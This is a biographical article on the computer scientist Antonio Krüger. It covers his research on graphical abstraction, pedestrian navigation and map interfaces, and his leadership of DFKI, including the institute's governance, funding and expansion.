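# Antonio Krüger: career from Saarland computer science to head of DFKI

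## Study, doctorate and first research in Saarbrücken, to 2003

Antonio Krüger (born 1967) is a German computer scientist. He has headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) since November 2019 and is also a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, where he took his degrees. In his early research, he studied how much a computer should show a person and what it should leave out.

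DFKI is a non-profit company founded in 1988 and owned jointly by public bodies and firms. The front matter of Krüger's diploma thesis, *PROXIMA* (1995), lists its ten shareholders at the time, including Siemens, IBM, Daimler-Benz and the Fraunhofer Gesellschaft, a German applied research organization. Project money came from the federal research ministry, the shareholders and other industrial contracts. DFKI then had two sites, Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, and a target of about 100 researchers. One of its six research areas was intelligent user interfaces, which use AI methods to adapt what they show to the user, the task or the device.

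DFKI is a company separate from Saarland University, and its links to the university are largely through people. A DFKI research department has its own subject and staff, and its scientific director is usually also a university professor. The professor's chair is a university post, with teaching and degree students, while the department is a unit of the company. Krüger's diploma thesis is an example of work that involved both institutions. He wrote it under Wolfgang Wahlster, a Saarland professor who later ran DFKI, as part of the research project WIP. The federal research ministry supported the work with a grant, and DFKI published it in its own document series. Krüger now holds posts at both institutions, and DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists the CEO post, the directorship of the Cognitive Assistants department and the Saarland chair.

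He received his diploma, at that time the usual first degree at a German university, in 1995. The CV lists the subject as computer science, while Team Digitale's *Antonio Krüger* (2017), a biography from the Italian government's digital team, lists computer science and economics. He then joined Saarland's graduate programme in cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, think and remember, and finished in 1999 with a doctorate in computer science (Dr.-Ing., the German engineering doctorate). He stayed at the university as a senior researcher until 2003 according to Team Digitale, or until 2004 according to the CV, but both sources agree that he started as a professor in Münster in 2004. In 2000 he also co-founded Eyeled, a university spin-off for mobile computing, where his role was to bring university research into the company's products.

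The German National Library's catalogue entry for Krüger's doctoral thesis, *Automatische Abstraktion in 3D-Graphiken* (2000), lists no supervisor. Wahlster is the obvious guess, because the doctoral work grew out of the diploma thesis and Krüger was advising students at Wahlster's chair soon afterwards.

### PROXIMA

Krüger studied graphical abstraction, his term for deliberately simplifying a picture or 3D model so that the details that matter stand out. In a manual, for example, an illustrator may reduce most of a circuit board to a few plain blocks but draw the switch that the reader has to press in detail. Krüger examined printed manuals, including ones for a sewing machine, a bicycle gear and a CD player, and identified seven techniques that illustrators use: leaving parts out, merging them, stretching them until neighbors touch, changing their relative size, drawing several in one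 line style, varying the thickness of lines, and replacing an object with a symbol.

PROXIMA, whose name is part of the word "approximation", automates five of these. Changing relative size and substituting symbols were left for future work. The program starts from a detailed 3D model made of blocks, cylinders and thin plates. The parts form a tree in which the board contains a bank of chips and the bank contains four single chips. In interactive mode, a user clicks on the parts to simplify and sets the parameters by hand. In automatic mode, the program determines how far to simplify the model.

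To do that, it needs a statement of what must be preserved. Krüger borrowed a scale of five visibility conditions from his colleague Thomas Rist and explained them with a photograph of a person. The person is *identifiable* if no one could mistake them for somebody else, and *classifiable* if a viewer can tell that it is a person but not who. *Discriminable* means only that the figure is distinct from the rest of the picture. *Perceptible* means that its size or color makes it noticeable, and *visible* that it has not disappeared altogether. Each condition includes all the weaker ones.

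A program can check the weaker conditions by comparing contrasts and overlaps, but it cannot tell from geometry alone whether a grey slab still looks like a row of chips. Krüger got around this with a table that a person has to fill in for each model. The table translates a condition on a whole into conditions on its parts. For the chip bank to stay classifiable, each of its four chips must stay discriminable; if the bank need only be discriminable, the chips need only be perceptible. PROXIMA applies the table down the tree until every part has a condition. When two conditions apply to the same part, PROXIMA uses the stricter one. Parts that the request does not mention get a default, which depends on the overall level of abstraction and on whether they belong to the foreground or the background.

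The simplification then starts with the smallest parts and works upward. PROXIMA finds parts with facing surfaces and moves those surfaces towards each other. If the gap between them has width d, one surface moves λd and the other (1 − λ)d, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Both parts therefore grow equally at λ = 0.5, while nearly all the growth is in one part at λ = 0.9. A set of rules chooses λ based on the conditions each part must meet. For example, if one part need only stay perceptible and its neighbor must stay discriminable, the rule sets λ to 0.7 and forbids a merger. If the rules allow a merger, parts that touch fuse into a single solid in the next step. A step can also remove a part completely. After each step, the program recalculates which parts are neighbors and which can be simplified further, and it stops when none can. Every intermediate picture meets all the conditions, so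 the program can stop early if time is short and still produce a usable picture.

In the last stage, PROXIMA works on the flat drawing instead of the model. It makes the outlines of background objects dashed and those of foreground objects thicker.

Krüger's main test object was the circuit board of a modem. In one run the picture was to draw attention to one switch and one indicator light, so both had to remain identifiable. The chip bank and the row of lights had to stay classifiable, and the loudspeaker had to stay visible. In the first step the gaps between the chips closed. The chip bank and the row of lights were simplified no further, because a merger would have made them unclassifiable. The components at the back of the board kept growing towards one another, as did the capacitors and the loudspeaker, until two new lumps replaced them. Another switch, at the front left, disappeared.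 Dashed and thickened lines were then applied, leaving a plain board on which the chosen switch and indicator light stood out.

Finding neighbors by comparing every surface with every other takes 18(n² − n) comparisons for n blocks, or about 178,000 for a model of 100 blocks, which took minutes on the Lisp workstation Krüger used. He limited the search to parts in the same group in the tree, and within the group to a small radius that widens only if the search finds nothing.

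Krüger called PROXIMA the most extensive and flexible tool of its kind, which is plausible, though it had few competitors. The only serious predecessor was APEX, which the American computer scientist Steven Feiner had published in 1985. APEX could handle only blocks parallel to the coordinate axes, and it calculated its simplifications in advance. PROXIMA made them on request, so the same board could yield different pictures for different purposes. The evidence consists of example pictures rather than trials with viewers. Besides the modem, Krüger used models of a lawn mower and a coffee machine, but only the modem board had a full table of conditions. For the other two, the program had only geometry to work with. The design's weak point is that much of what looks like judgment in the modem pictures is knowledge that somebody typed in beforehand. Krüger left some extensions for later, including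 an automatic check on whether the finished picture was still recognizable.

PROXIMA found some use inside the research group. It could supply simplified drawings to WIP, a system that composed illustrated instructions from text and graphics. Two of the group's illustration tools, TOPAS and AWI, also used it.

### ARP and the doctoral thesis

Krüger continued to work on the idea in the graduate programme. With Andreas Butz, who had written his diploma thesis under Wahlster on automatic animation, he looked at moving pictures, where every unnecessary part takes up computing time in each frame. *Lean Modeling* sets out their plan to have one component simplify the models and another produce the animation, so that the level of detail would suit both the viewer's attention and the machine's capacity.

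By 1998 PROXIMA had a successor, ARP. It was needed because merging parts sometimes produced odd shapes, found in no real device, that drew attention to a background meant to be unobtrusive. Krüger (1998) intended ARP to keep unimportant details from distracting the viewer, while also saving computing resources.

Krüger and Christoph Stahl, then a computer science student in Saarbrücken, illustrated the procedure in *Graphical Abstraction and 3D-Hypergraphics* (1998), presented at a workshop in Brighton. Their example is a picture meant to help someone identify "switch A" on a device. PROXIMA would have needed a list of conditions for the parts, whereas ARP applies attention rules to the picture's purpose to determine where the viewer should look. The region around switch A is an obvious choice. If the viewer has never seen the device, the rules also add landmarks, conspicuous parts that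 help locate the switch, because a sharply drawn switch on a featureless box gives no clue to where on the box it is.

ARP can simplify everything outside these regions, and a further set of rules determines how strongly. It then produces a trial picture and runs a simple edge detector over it, a standard image-processing method that finds abrupt changes of brightness, to help show whether any area that should not attract attention still stands out. If one does, ARP simplifies it further and checks again. PROXIMA had no such check and stopped when its conditions did not allow it to go further. ARP's check is crude because edges only approximate what attracts attention, and only an experiment with people could show how well they do so.

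According to Stahl (2001), in *V.A.I*, a diploma thesis that Krüger advised, ARP was also new in accepting any model made of polygons, as most 3D models are. PROXIMA had needed models built from its three basic shapes. ARP simplified models using a method by the computer scientist Jarek Rossignac, which lays a grid of cells over the object and merges all the corner points within each cell into one. Triangles wholly inside a cell shrink to a point and disappear. Larger cells give a coarser result.

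ARP also adjusted the level of abstraction to the screen and the reader. It simplified drawings more for low-resolution displays and produced bare sketches for displays without colors or shades of grey. It gave laypeople more detail than experts, who can fill in the rest from what they know. In Stahl's sample manual for a video recorder, each instruction has its own drawing of the machine. The drawing shows the buttons for that step in full and omits the others or merges them into a bar.

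Stahl describes ARP as part of Krüger's dissertation and dates it to 1999. Krüger was already presenting the system under that name in 1998, so 1999 is more likely the year he completed the thesis. The thesis was published as a 218-page book in 2000. Krüger originally intended ARP for PPP, another DFKI system for illustrated explanations.

Some of the work described in the Brighton paper was still planned. Krüger and Stahl wanted to connect ARP to a 3D browser so that someone exploring a model of, say, the Capitol in Washington could start with a rough shape and click wherever they wanted more detail. At that stage, this worked only with simplifications calculated in advance. Stahl's finished system of 2001 included a version in which ARP made them during browsing. The most important experiment, an eye-tracking study to find out where abstraction helps people focus, was in preparation in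 1998.

### From drawings to directions

From 1999 on, Krüger's published work moved from manuals to navigation, which poses much the same problem as the picture of switch A. Useful directions are short, mention the right landmarks, and depend on whether the person asking is strolling or hurrying to catch a train. The work was part of REAL, a project in a large Saarland University research program on "resource-adaptive" processes. A resource-adaptive system here adjusts its output to the limits of the device and of the user's attention.

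*A Resource-Adaptive Mobile Navigation System* (Baus, Krüger and Wahlster, 2002) described the result, a pedestrian guide that worked both indoors and outdoors. Satellite navigation was already common in expensive cars, but pedestrians are harder to guide because they go indoors, where satellite signals fail, turn around on the spot, and may be carrying luggage or talking on the phone. REAL took this into account when choosing a route, and would use a slightly longer one if the directions were simpler.

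Indoors, the system used infrared light. Handheld computers had infrared ports, but these could maintain a two-way connection over at most two meters. The group built strong transmitters with a range of up to twenty meters, mounted them on ceilings and pillars, and used them for one-way broadcasts that repeated in a cycle, like teletext. A handheld that received a transmitter's signal was therefore near it, and displayed the information being sent. Since the handheld sent nothing back, the building could not track its owner.

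Each transmitter sent a small tree of pages. The root page showed an arrow in the direction to walk, the next level showed a larger piece of the route, and deeper pages gave background such as opening hours or a bus schedule. The transmitter repeated pages near the root more often than deeper ones, so a person who hurried past received little more than the arrow, while someone who lingered also got a help button, then more of the map, then the background. The amount of detail therefore depended on walking speed, although nothing in the building measured it, and users could get more detail by standing still.

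Outdoors, a satellite receiver and an electronic compass took over. The walker carried a small notebook computer in a backpack and wore glasses with a tiny display. Here the system did measure speed, and it also tracked how accurate its position reading was. When the reading was accurate to about five meters, the system could show the buildings ahead as the walker saw them. At nearer twenty meters, such a view might have shown the wrong street, so the system tended to show a map from above, with a larger "you are here" dot. For someone moving fast, it showed a wider stretch of map with fewer labels. The labels were also menu items, so a person in a hurry had fewer choices to make.

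The drawings are the most direct link to the earlier work. A central server held the 3D model of the building and produced a detailed view for the glasses' display and a black-and-white sketch for the handheld. It also planned indoor and outdoor directions from shared data, so that a walker leaving a building should barely notice the change from infrared to satellite positioning.

All of this ran as a prototype. Baus and colleagues reported extensive tests of the indoor part in their own department and a trial of the outdoor part on the campus, but gave no figures for either, such as how many people took part or how often they went wrong. The tests therefore establish only that the technology worked. After moving to Münster, Krüger ran experiments on whether such directions help people and what walkers learn about a place while following them. The group also planned a version of the system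 that would observe how people handle objects around them and infer what they were trying to do.

The Saarbrücken work also included the BMW Personal Navigator, which Krüger, Butz, Stahl and colleagues presented in *The Connected User Interface* in January 2004. The user planned an event and the route to it on a desktop computer, drove there with the car's navigation system, and finished on foot with a handheld guide that worked indoors and out. REAL had generated every display from one central server, but for the BMW system the group kept three specialized interfaces and focused on connecting them. They reasoned that existing navigation services usually did their one job well but failed as soon as the traveler's situation changed.

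## Professor in Münster and again in Saarbrücken, 2004 to 2019

In 2004 Krüger became professor of geoinformatics at the University of Münster in northwestern Germany. Geoinformatics uses computing to collect, analyze and display information about places, most familiarly in digital maps and navigation systems. Krüger's previous five years of work on directions for pedestrians suited the field well.

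The post was a C3 professorship, one grade below a full chair on the German pay scale of the time, and Team Digitale calls it an associate professorship. Krüger was also managing director of the Institute for Geoinformatics, from 2005 according to Team Digitale or from 2006 according to the DFKI CV. Both give 2009 as the year he left. A press release by DFKI's spokesman, *Change in DFKI Management* (Karger, 2019), gives 2006 to 2008 for both the professorship and the directorship. That is probably a mistake, because DFKI's online biography of Krüger also gives 2004 to 2009. He kept a link with Saarbrücken throughout, and a 2006 paper lists him at both DFKI and Münster.

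### What people learn while a device guides them

In Münster, Krüger began to study what people remember of a place after a device has guided them through it. Researchers in this field distinguish two kinds of knowledge that help people find their way without a device. Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of places and turns along a path, while survey knowledge is knowing how places lie relative to one another, as on a map. A walker with only route knowledge can repeat the walk but will struggle to find a shortcut.

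In a field experiment published in 2004, Krüger, Ilhan Aslan and Hubert Zimmer gave people step-by-step directions, either spoken or as pictures. Some used a handheld computer and others a small display clipped to glasses. Participants learned the route fairly well with either device. Women did slightly better with pictures than with speech, while the format made no difference for men. Survey knowledge was poor in every condition, and participants could not place the landmarks correctly in relation to each other, as Aslan, Schwalm and colleagues recalled in *Acquisition of Spatial Knowledge in Location Aware Mobile Pedestrian Navigation Systems* (2006).

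Krüger and his co-authors tried to fix this in their own study. They recruited 48 students, half of them women, to walk a route through a zoo whose paths the students did not know. The route took about 25 minutes and had 16 landmarks, each a distinctive-looking crossing. The handheld computer gave no signals or instructions between crossings. Shortly before each one, it gave a signal through a headset and then an instruction for about twelve seconds.

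An experimenter followed about 20 meters behind and pressed a button on a second handheld whenever the walker neared a crossing, which triggered the next instruction over a wireless link. The participants did not know that a person, rather than the device, was tracking their position. Such "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person does part of the machine's job, keep positioning errors out of the results.

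Aslan and colleagues divided the students into three groups of 16. A control group received only spoken directions. The other two groups, one with spoken and one with visual directions, also saw a small overview map. The map showed the previous, current and next crossing and the paths between them, with an animation indicating the direction of travel. Earlier research had found that people can assemble a whole map in their heads from fragments, and the team hoped the walkers would do the same.

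After the walk, the students were tested on route knowledge by looking at photographs of the crossings in random order and recalling which way they had gone at each. To test survey knowledge, they placed small pictures of the crossings on an empty area representing the zoo, and then again on a simple map. The score was the average distance, in pixels, between each picture's correct position and where the student put it.

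After a single walk, students got 78% of the directions right, or about 13 of the 16 crossings. Neither the type of guidance nor gender made a significant difference. The overview map did not improve the placement of the pictures either. The groups that had it did slightly worse than the control group (p = 0.075, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). This is only weak evidence that the map made placement worse, but it makes it unlikely that a larger sample would have shown a sizable benefit.

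The result surprised the group enough that they checked whether anyone could learn the layout of this zoo. They gave another 16 people the same information on paper, with the route split into four parts. Before each part, participants studied a sheet, drew the direction to take at every crossing, handed the sheet back and walked from memory. They recalled the turns nearly perfectly and placed the crossings significantly more accurately than the people who had used a device.

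People could therefore learn the zoo's layout, but the comparison does not show that paper is better than a screen. The paper group also had to plan and memorize every stretch before walking it, and that may have been what helped. Aslan and colleagues agreed, suggesting that some active mental work might be necessary and that designers should not always try to reduce the user's effort. The earlier Saarbrücken guides were designed to require as little effort as possible from a hurried walker, so they may have been good at getting people to the station but bad at teaching them where it was.

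Later studies mostly support the point about effort. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) had 64 people follow a route in Zurich with one of four versions of a navigation system. The versions differed in whether the system or the user did two jobs: working out the current position, and deciding when and where to pay attention to the surroundings. All four groups followed the route about equally well, but those who had used the more automated versions tended to make mistakes when they had to walk back without help. In their review of earlier work, Brügger and colleagues also report that people with navigation systems usually arrive sooner than people with paper maps but know less about where they have been.

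Later studies give less support to the claim that mobile guides fail to convey survey knowledge. In *Spatial Knowledge Acquired from Pedestrian Urban Navigation Systems* (2017), Bertel, Dressel and colleagues compared a sparse display that guided people by touch with a richer map. Their results suggested that people gained better route knowledge with touch and better survey knowledge with the map. In *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge* (2025), Ying, Hilton and colleagues tested 45 people after one walk of about 700 meters with a map on a tablet. When participants pointed from the starting point to buildings along the route, they were off by 51 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. They also recalled 54% of the turns, compared with 33% for guessing.

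These walkers had advantages over the zoo visitors. They could zoom and move a map of the entire route for as long as they liked, they knew a test was coming, and they walked the route back unaided before taking it. Ying and colleagues did not compare the tablet with paper, so paper may still be better. But the zoo result probably applies to one kind of guide, which showed three crossings at a time for a few seconds, and not to mobile maps in general.

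### Phones over paper maps

Krüger worked with Johannes Schöning, a researcher at the Münster institute, and Michael Rohs of Deutsche Telekom Laboratories in Berlin on combining printed maps with phones. A large printed map gives a good overview but cannot be updated, while a phone has current information but a small screen. In their system, the user holds a camera phone over a paper map. The phone's screen shows the part of the map under it and adds details not on the paper, such as the price of each parking lot. Researchers call this a magic lens, by analogy with a magnifying glass.

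For this to work, the phone must detect exactly which part of the map it is over. In a 2007 prototype, the group printed a regular grid of tiny black dots on the map. The phone compared the camera image with a stored copy of the map and calculated its position from the match. Earlier versions had used larger printed markers, which covered useful parts of the map.

Rohs, Schöning and colleagues (2007), in *Map Navigation with Mobile Devices*, tested whether the paper map helps by having participants search a map for a particular item using three methods. With a joystick, they shifted the map on the screen while the phone stayed still. With the "dynamic peephole", they moved the phone itself as if it were a window onto a larger map, but there was nothing useful to see outside the screen. The magic lens worked the same way, except that the paper map was visible behind the phone. The map was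 an A3 sheet with about 17 items (137 per square meter).

Both methods that involved moving the phone outperformed the joystick. Surprisingly, the visible map brought no significant further gain in speed, even though it let people see where to go next.

The group suspected that the items had been too close together. In *Impact of Item Density on the Utility of Visual Context*, Rohs, Schleicher and colleagues report an experiment in which 16 students wore an eye tracker while looking for the cheapest of 20 parking lots. Often the next parking sign was already on the phone's screen, so there was no reason to look up at the map behind it.

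Rohs, Essl and colleagues then varied the spacing of the parking signs in *Impact of Item Density on Magic Lens Interactions* (2009). Seventeen students again had to find the cheapest parking lot. A 42-inch background screen displayed either a city map with the signs on it or an abstract pattern that gave no clue to where the signs were. The prices appeared only on the phone. There were 2, 4, 8 or 16 signs, spread over the whole screen or half of it, and their positions changed after every trial.

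On average a search took 26.7 seconds, and in 12.4% of trials the student picked the wrong parking lot. The visible map cut search time by about 44% on both the large and the small background. With fewer than 20 signs per square meter on the map, the reduction was over 50%, but at 65, the highest density tested, it was small. This fits the 2007 result, since the map used then was twice as dense as that. On the large background the map also reduced errors, from 19% to 13%. Students preferred having the map even when it did not make them faster.

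Rohs and colleagues offered two explanations for the effect of density. Looking up from the phone takes time because the eyes have to refocus at a different distance, and people find it hard to shift their attention away from things near their hands. When the next sign is close, it may be quicker to move the phone. They advised filtering the items first, so that few enough remain for the paper map to be worth looking at.

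The magic lens's advantage over the joystick did not extend to touchscreens. In March 2013, Grubert, Pahud and colleagues tested a magic lens at an Austrian ski resort for *The Utility of Magic Lens Interfaces on Handheld Devices*, asking 18 people to find the cheapest of 16 restaurants on a poster about one and a half meters wide. People were significantly faster when they dragged a digital map with a finger, even though the lens tracking was much better than in the Münster experiments, where it had worked only within 6 to 21 centimeters of the map and updated about ten times a second. The poster also had only 12 items per square meter, so by the earlier findings the visible map should have helped a great deal.

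In a laboratory test with 21 people, Grubert and colleagues found that the magic lens was slower than the alternative on smaller maps and matched its speed on larger ones, where users also found the lens less demanding. Much of the lens's advantage in 2007 therefore seems to have come from how clumsy the joystick was.

### PhotoMap

PhotoMap used printed maps in a simpler way. In 2008, Cheverst, Schöning and colleagues presented the idea in *Photomap*: photographing a public "you are here" map and navigating with the photo, with a marker for the walker's current position. Such maps often show footpaths, departments or flower beds that the digital maps of the time left out.

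A photo of a public map has no coordinates, so the phone can't match it to the ground on its own. In *PhotoMap* (2009), Schöning, Cheverst and colleagues describe two methods. In one, the user marks the "you are here" dot on the photo, and the phone links that point to its satellite position. The user then walks 25 to 100 meters and marks the new position. Two known points are enough to work out the scale if north is at the top. In the other method, the phone lays the photo half-transparently over a digital map, pinned at the dot, and the user stretches or turns it until the two match. This works on the spot but requires a digital map. The group had photographed 93 public maps in 21 cities to see what was feasible. Of these, 81% had north at the top and 62% had a dot.

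In January 2009, ten students used PhotoMap to find two places on a hospital site in Münster, a walk of about 2.1 kilometers with 15 turns. Each student photographed the map, but the phone secretly replaced the photo with one the researchers had already aligned, either correctly or with an error of about five meters. Everyone arrived, with wrong turns at 2.1% of the turning points, and nobody noticed the swap. The test supports navigating by photo, but the students did not have to align the photo themselves, which is the harder step.

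Schöning and colleagues also concluded that the five-meter error made no difference to speed or wrong turns. But they printed F values above 50 for both comparisons, which with this number of trials would mean a very clear difference, so the conclusion, the statistics or both must be wrong. A misprint in the statistics is more likely, given that all the students found their way.

### Return to Saarbrücken

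In 2009 Krüger returned to Saarland University as a full professor of computer science at W3, the top grade of the newer German pay scale. He holds the Globus Endowed Chair, named after the retail company that funds it. He brought some of the Münster work with him. Schöning submitted his doctoral thesis, *Advanced User Interfaces for Spatial Information* (2009), in Saarbrücken, with Krüger as first reviewer and Wahlster as head of the examining committee.

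Krüger has headed the Ubiquitous Media Technology Lab at the university since 2009. Ubiquitous computing means building computers into everyday objects and places rather than only into desktop machines. The infrared transmitters of REAL were an early example from his work. According to Team Digitale, his research topics by 2017 included networks of interactive displays, augmented reality on mobile devices, and touch-sensitive tables and other surfaces.

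He also became interested in wearable devices, and in 2016 gave a talk on using them in sports and leisure. That interest has lasted, and the current projects listed in the Ubiquitous Media Technology Lab's *Prof. Dr. Antonio Krüger* include ones on protecting privacy when people use wearable computers, designing touch sensations for mixed reality, and combining athletes' performance data with how they feel.

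In 2010 he set up Saarland's degree program in media informatics, which applies computer science to digital media and how people interact with them. He was still responsible for it when he became CEO of DFKI in 2019.

Krüger was general chair of the German Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2012 and of UbiComp, a major conference on ubiquitous computing, in 2016. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the steering committee of the conference on intelligent user interfaces, the field he had started in. By late 2019 he had published more than 200 articles, according to Karger.

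### The Innovative Retail Laboratory

After his return to DFKI, Krüger's main job was to direct the Innovative Retail Laboratory, which develops technology for shops. He had already worked on several of the problems that arise in shops, where people on foot look for particular things in a crowded indoor space, often in a hurry. In 2002 he, Butz and two colleagues had also published a study of whether people would accept a shopping guide that took their location into account. As in the zoo, a person behind the scenes supplied the location.

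It is hard to judge how far the laboratory changed actual shops. In its biography of Krüger, DFKI states that many of his findings have "found their way into applications in retail and other industrial domains", but it doesn't name any products or retailers or give a number of stores. That description would fit both a system that a chain uses every day and a demonstration that ran for a few weeks.

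DFKI's own documents are also inconsistent about when he stopped running the laboratory. The CV dates the end of his directorship to 2018, but Karger's release of November 2019 and the online biography, written after he became CEO, both list it among his current posts. The CV is more likely to be right because it gives a specific end date, while the other two share much of their wording and may repeat an older description of him.

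## Appointment as CEO and the running of DFKI since 2019

Krüger was DFKI's second new CEO in 2019. Wolfgang Wahlster, who had run the company since 1997, handed it over to the computer scientist Jana Koehler on 1 February. Koehler had been a research assistant at DFKI between 1990 and 1996. She had since worked for the elevator maker Schindler, an IBM research laboratory and a university of applied sciences in Lucerne, and had co-written BPMN 2.0, a standard for drawing business processes as diagrams. According to DFKI (2019), she was appointed after an international call and a process that began in 2017. She also took over Wahlster's chair at Saarland University, and he stayed on as an adviser.

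On 7 November 2019 the supervisory board and Koehler agreed to end her appointment, and the board named Krüger CEO. According to Karger, Koehler said that her work had already led to very good results, but that "there was clearly too little time for my scientific focus". She moved to a new research department in Saarbrücken, Algorithmic Business and Production.

Koehler's reason is plausible, since she had started as CEO and as a professor on the same day. But both sides had agreed to publish that explanation, and they would probably have chosen similar words if they had disagreed about something else. The board had spent more than a year finding her and replaced her on the day she stepped down, so it must have approached Krüger beforehand. Its chairman, Hans Aukes, called him an internal candidate with an excellent reputation. Aukes left at the same meeting after 13 years, and Gabriël Clemens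 of the Saarland energy company VSE took over as chairman.

By July 2026 neither Koehler nor her department appeared on DFKI's list of research departments. Krüger is still CEO according to his online DFKI biography, which also mentions an agreement DFKI signed with the French institute Inria in June 2026. Neither the biography nor the 2019 announcement gives a term of office.

### Who decides what

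DFKI has two managing directors, and both can legally represent it. Its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists lists Krüger as scientific and technical director and Helmut Ditzer as commercial director (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Ditzer, previously head of controlling at Swiss Post Solutions, became finance chief on 3 May 2021. He is accountable for all financial and business matters, which at the time included controlling the finances of more than 250 research projects, according to DFKI (2021).

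DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board* lists 28 heads of research departments as members of the management board. Krüger is one of them because he also runs a department. Four others also direct the sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Lower Saxony.

A CEO's ability to steer such an organization depends on how it is funded, and DFKI receives no institutional base funding. An institute with a fixed public budget can start work on a new subject by moving money to it, whereas DFKI must first win a grant or a contract. Much of its direction therefore probably comes from what the department heads propose and what ministries and companies will pay for.

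The supervisory board appoints the managing directors and can agree to end their appointments, as it did with Koehler. Its members represent the federal research ministry, several states, four universities, the Fraunhofer Gesellschaft and the industrial shareholders. Krüger has worked with three of its chairmen, all from industry. Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom succeeded Clemens as chairman in November 2022, and Oscar-Werner Reif of the laboratory supplier Sartorius was elected for three years on 20 November 2025.

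Sartorius is a DFKI shareholder and has run a joint AI laboratory with DFKI in Kaiserslautern since 2019 (DFKI, 2025). The chair of the body overseeing Krüger therefore works for a company that uses DFKI's research. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when partners own the company. They help keep the research close to practice, but they also give the overseers an interest in particular projects.

Outside scientists check the publicly funded projects twice a year. Around 2023 their chairman was Andreas Butz, by then a professor in Munich, whom DFKI lists first among the members of its scientific advisory board. Butz and Krüger had worked together in Saarbrücken on animation and on the BMW navigator, so Butz was reviewing projects at a former colleague's institute. Such ties are common in a small field, and Butz knew the subject well.

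Wahlster also kept a role in DFKI's dealings with politicians. In February 2024, DFKI's register entry listed only him as directly representing its interests to parliament and government. The 2026 entry lists seven people, including Wahlster, Krüger and Ditzer.

### Growth and where the money comes from

DFKI usually reports its size as "financial volume". The last two figures in the table are the total output from its annual accounts, which may not be quite the same measure.

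| Year | € million |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 14.1 |
| 2017 | 45.9 |
| 2018 | 48.9 |
| 2019 | 56.6 |
| 2020 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 76.3 |
| 2022 | about 82.6 |
| 2024 | 96.2 (total output) |
| 2025 | 93.8 (total output) |

DFKI was growing fast long before Krüger took over. Its volume more than tripled from 2006 to 2018, an average increase of about 11% a year, and DFKI (2019) credits this growth to Aukes's chairmanship. Between 2018 and 2022 the average was about 14%, but that includes a 16% rise in 2019, when Krüger was in office for only the last eight weeks. DFKI (2022) similarly links the later growth to Clemens's chairmanship. It originally estimated the 2022 volume at €82.8 million.

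Staff numbers also rose. In 2017 DFKI had 567 professional staff and 452 student employees, according to a DFKI fact sheet. Its *Company Profile* now lists about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students, working on more than 560 projects.

Conditions were good when Krüger started. In February 2019, nine months before his appointment, Wahlster said at the ceremony for Koehler that more German states wanted a DFKI site, that many companies wanted to become shareholders, and that the federal government would strengthen research at the national AI centers and create 100 new AI professorships (DFKI, 2019). DFKI would probably have grown somewhat in the following years under any competent CEO.

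Public grants to DFKI have since fallen. Federal ministries paid about €54.9 million in 2023, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), then €48.4 million in 2024 and €43.0 million in 2025. These totals are sums of the grants in DFKI's register entries, each given to the nearest €10,000. Most of the drop came from the economics ministry, whose grants fell from €19.0 million to €9.1 million in two years. The research ministry remained the largest funder, with €25.5 million in 2025. European Commission grants also fell, from €10.1 million to €8.6 million.

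The states made up for about half of this loss, raising their grants from €11.0 million in 2023 to €17.8 million in 2025. Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate, home to the two oldest sites, each paid around €1.2 million in 2024, as Lobbyregister recorded in January 2026, and more than €3 million in 2025. Public grants totalled about €71 million in 2025, equivalent to roughly three quarters of DFKI's output.

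DFKI's total output, which adjusts revenue for changes in the stock of unfinished projects, fell by 2.5% in 2025. Revenue alone rose from €88.2 million to €119.6 million, according to DFKI's *Jahresabschluss 2025*. Much of the increase was for work done in earlier years, which the accounts had carried as unfinished projects. That stock shrank by €25.8 million in 2025, after growing by €8.0 million in 2024.

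Staff costs, by far the largest expense, fell from €75.5 million to €72.1 million. DFKI ended the year with a surplus of about €48,000, after a loss of €331,000 in 2024. A non-profit company does not need a large surplus, but DFKI has little to fall back on if grants keep shrinking. Its cash and bank balances fell from €13.9 million to €6.4 million during 2025.

Krüger sustained the growth he inherited, including through the pandemic, and DFKI roughly broke even when federal money declined. These figures support only a modest judgment of him as a manager, because they cannot show how DFKI would have done under Koehler or anyone else. Clemens also mentioned discussing an evaluation by the federal research ministry, which might be better evidence of the quality of the work, but DFKI's release does not give the findings.

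Most of the research is also other people's work. DFKI's *AI as a Transformer*, a magazine issue from November 2025 with an editorial by Krüger, presents several projects meant to bring AI into industry. In one of them, ESCADE, Wolfgang Maaß's department in Saarbrücken shrinks AI models to save electricity. The researchers train a small "student" model to do one task of a large "teacher" model, and report size reductions of up to 90%. At the steel company Stahl Holding Saar, they replaced a large image model for sorting scrap with a smaller one made for the job, which in some cases also performed better.

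Andreas Dengel, the Kaiserslautern site director, presented the Yield Consortium, a project that predicts harvests months ahead from satellite images and data on weather, soil and past yields. Its partners include BASF Digital Farming, John Deere and Munich Re. DFKI reports an accuracy of more than 90% for wheat in the United States. This figure is hard to judge without a comparison, because a guess based on the average of past harvests might be nearly as accurate.

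In an interview in the same issue, Krüger said that DFKI had more than 400 projects with partners in industry and society, but that research has an impact only once it is part of a social context. DFKI puts this idea into practice most clearly in its "Transfer Labs", where it works with an industrial partner over the long term. Koehler announced the labs when she took office, and Krüger continued them. In these labs, which include the Sartorius laboratory, the partner's employees join DFKI's research teams, so the company gets both a prototype and people who know how it works.

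### New sites and foreign partners

DFKI's expansion under Krüger followed the interest from the states that Wahlster had described. It opened a branch in Lübeck in 2021 and a laboratory in Darmstadt in 2022. In Lower Saxony, DFKI had only a laboratory in May 2021 but a full site by November 2022. Darmstadt has since become a full site too, and Lübeck is now a laboratory. DFKI also has a branch office in Trier and a laboratory in Berlin, which has moved to a former lanolin factory. A branch in St. Wendel, in Saarland, was listed among its locations in 2021 but no longer is.

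Each new site also adds a state that funds research there. In 2025 Lower Saxony gave €5.4 million for Oldenburg and Osnabrück, Hesse €1.9 million for Darmstadt, and Schleswig-Holstein €1.7 million for Lübeck. Because DFKI has no base funding, this makes new sites attractive even when its researchers could work together from fewer places.

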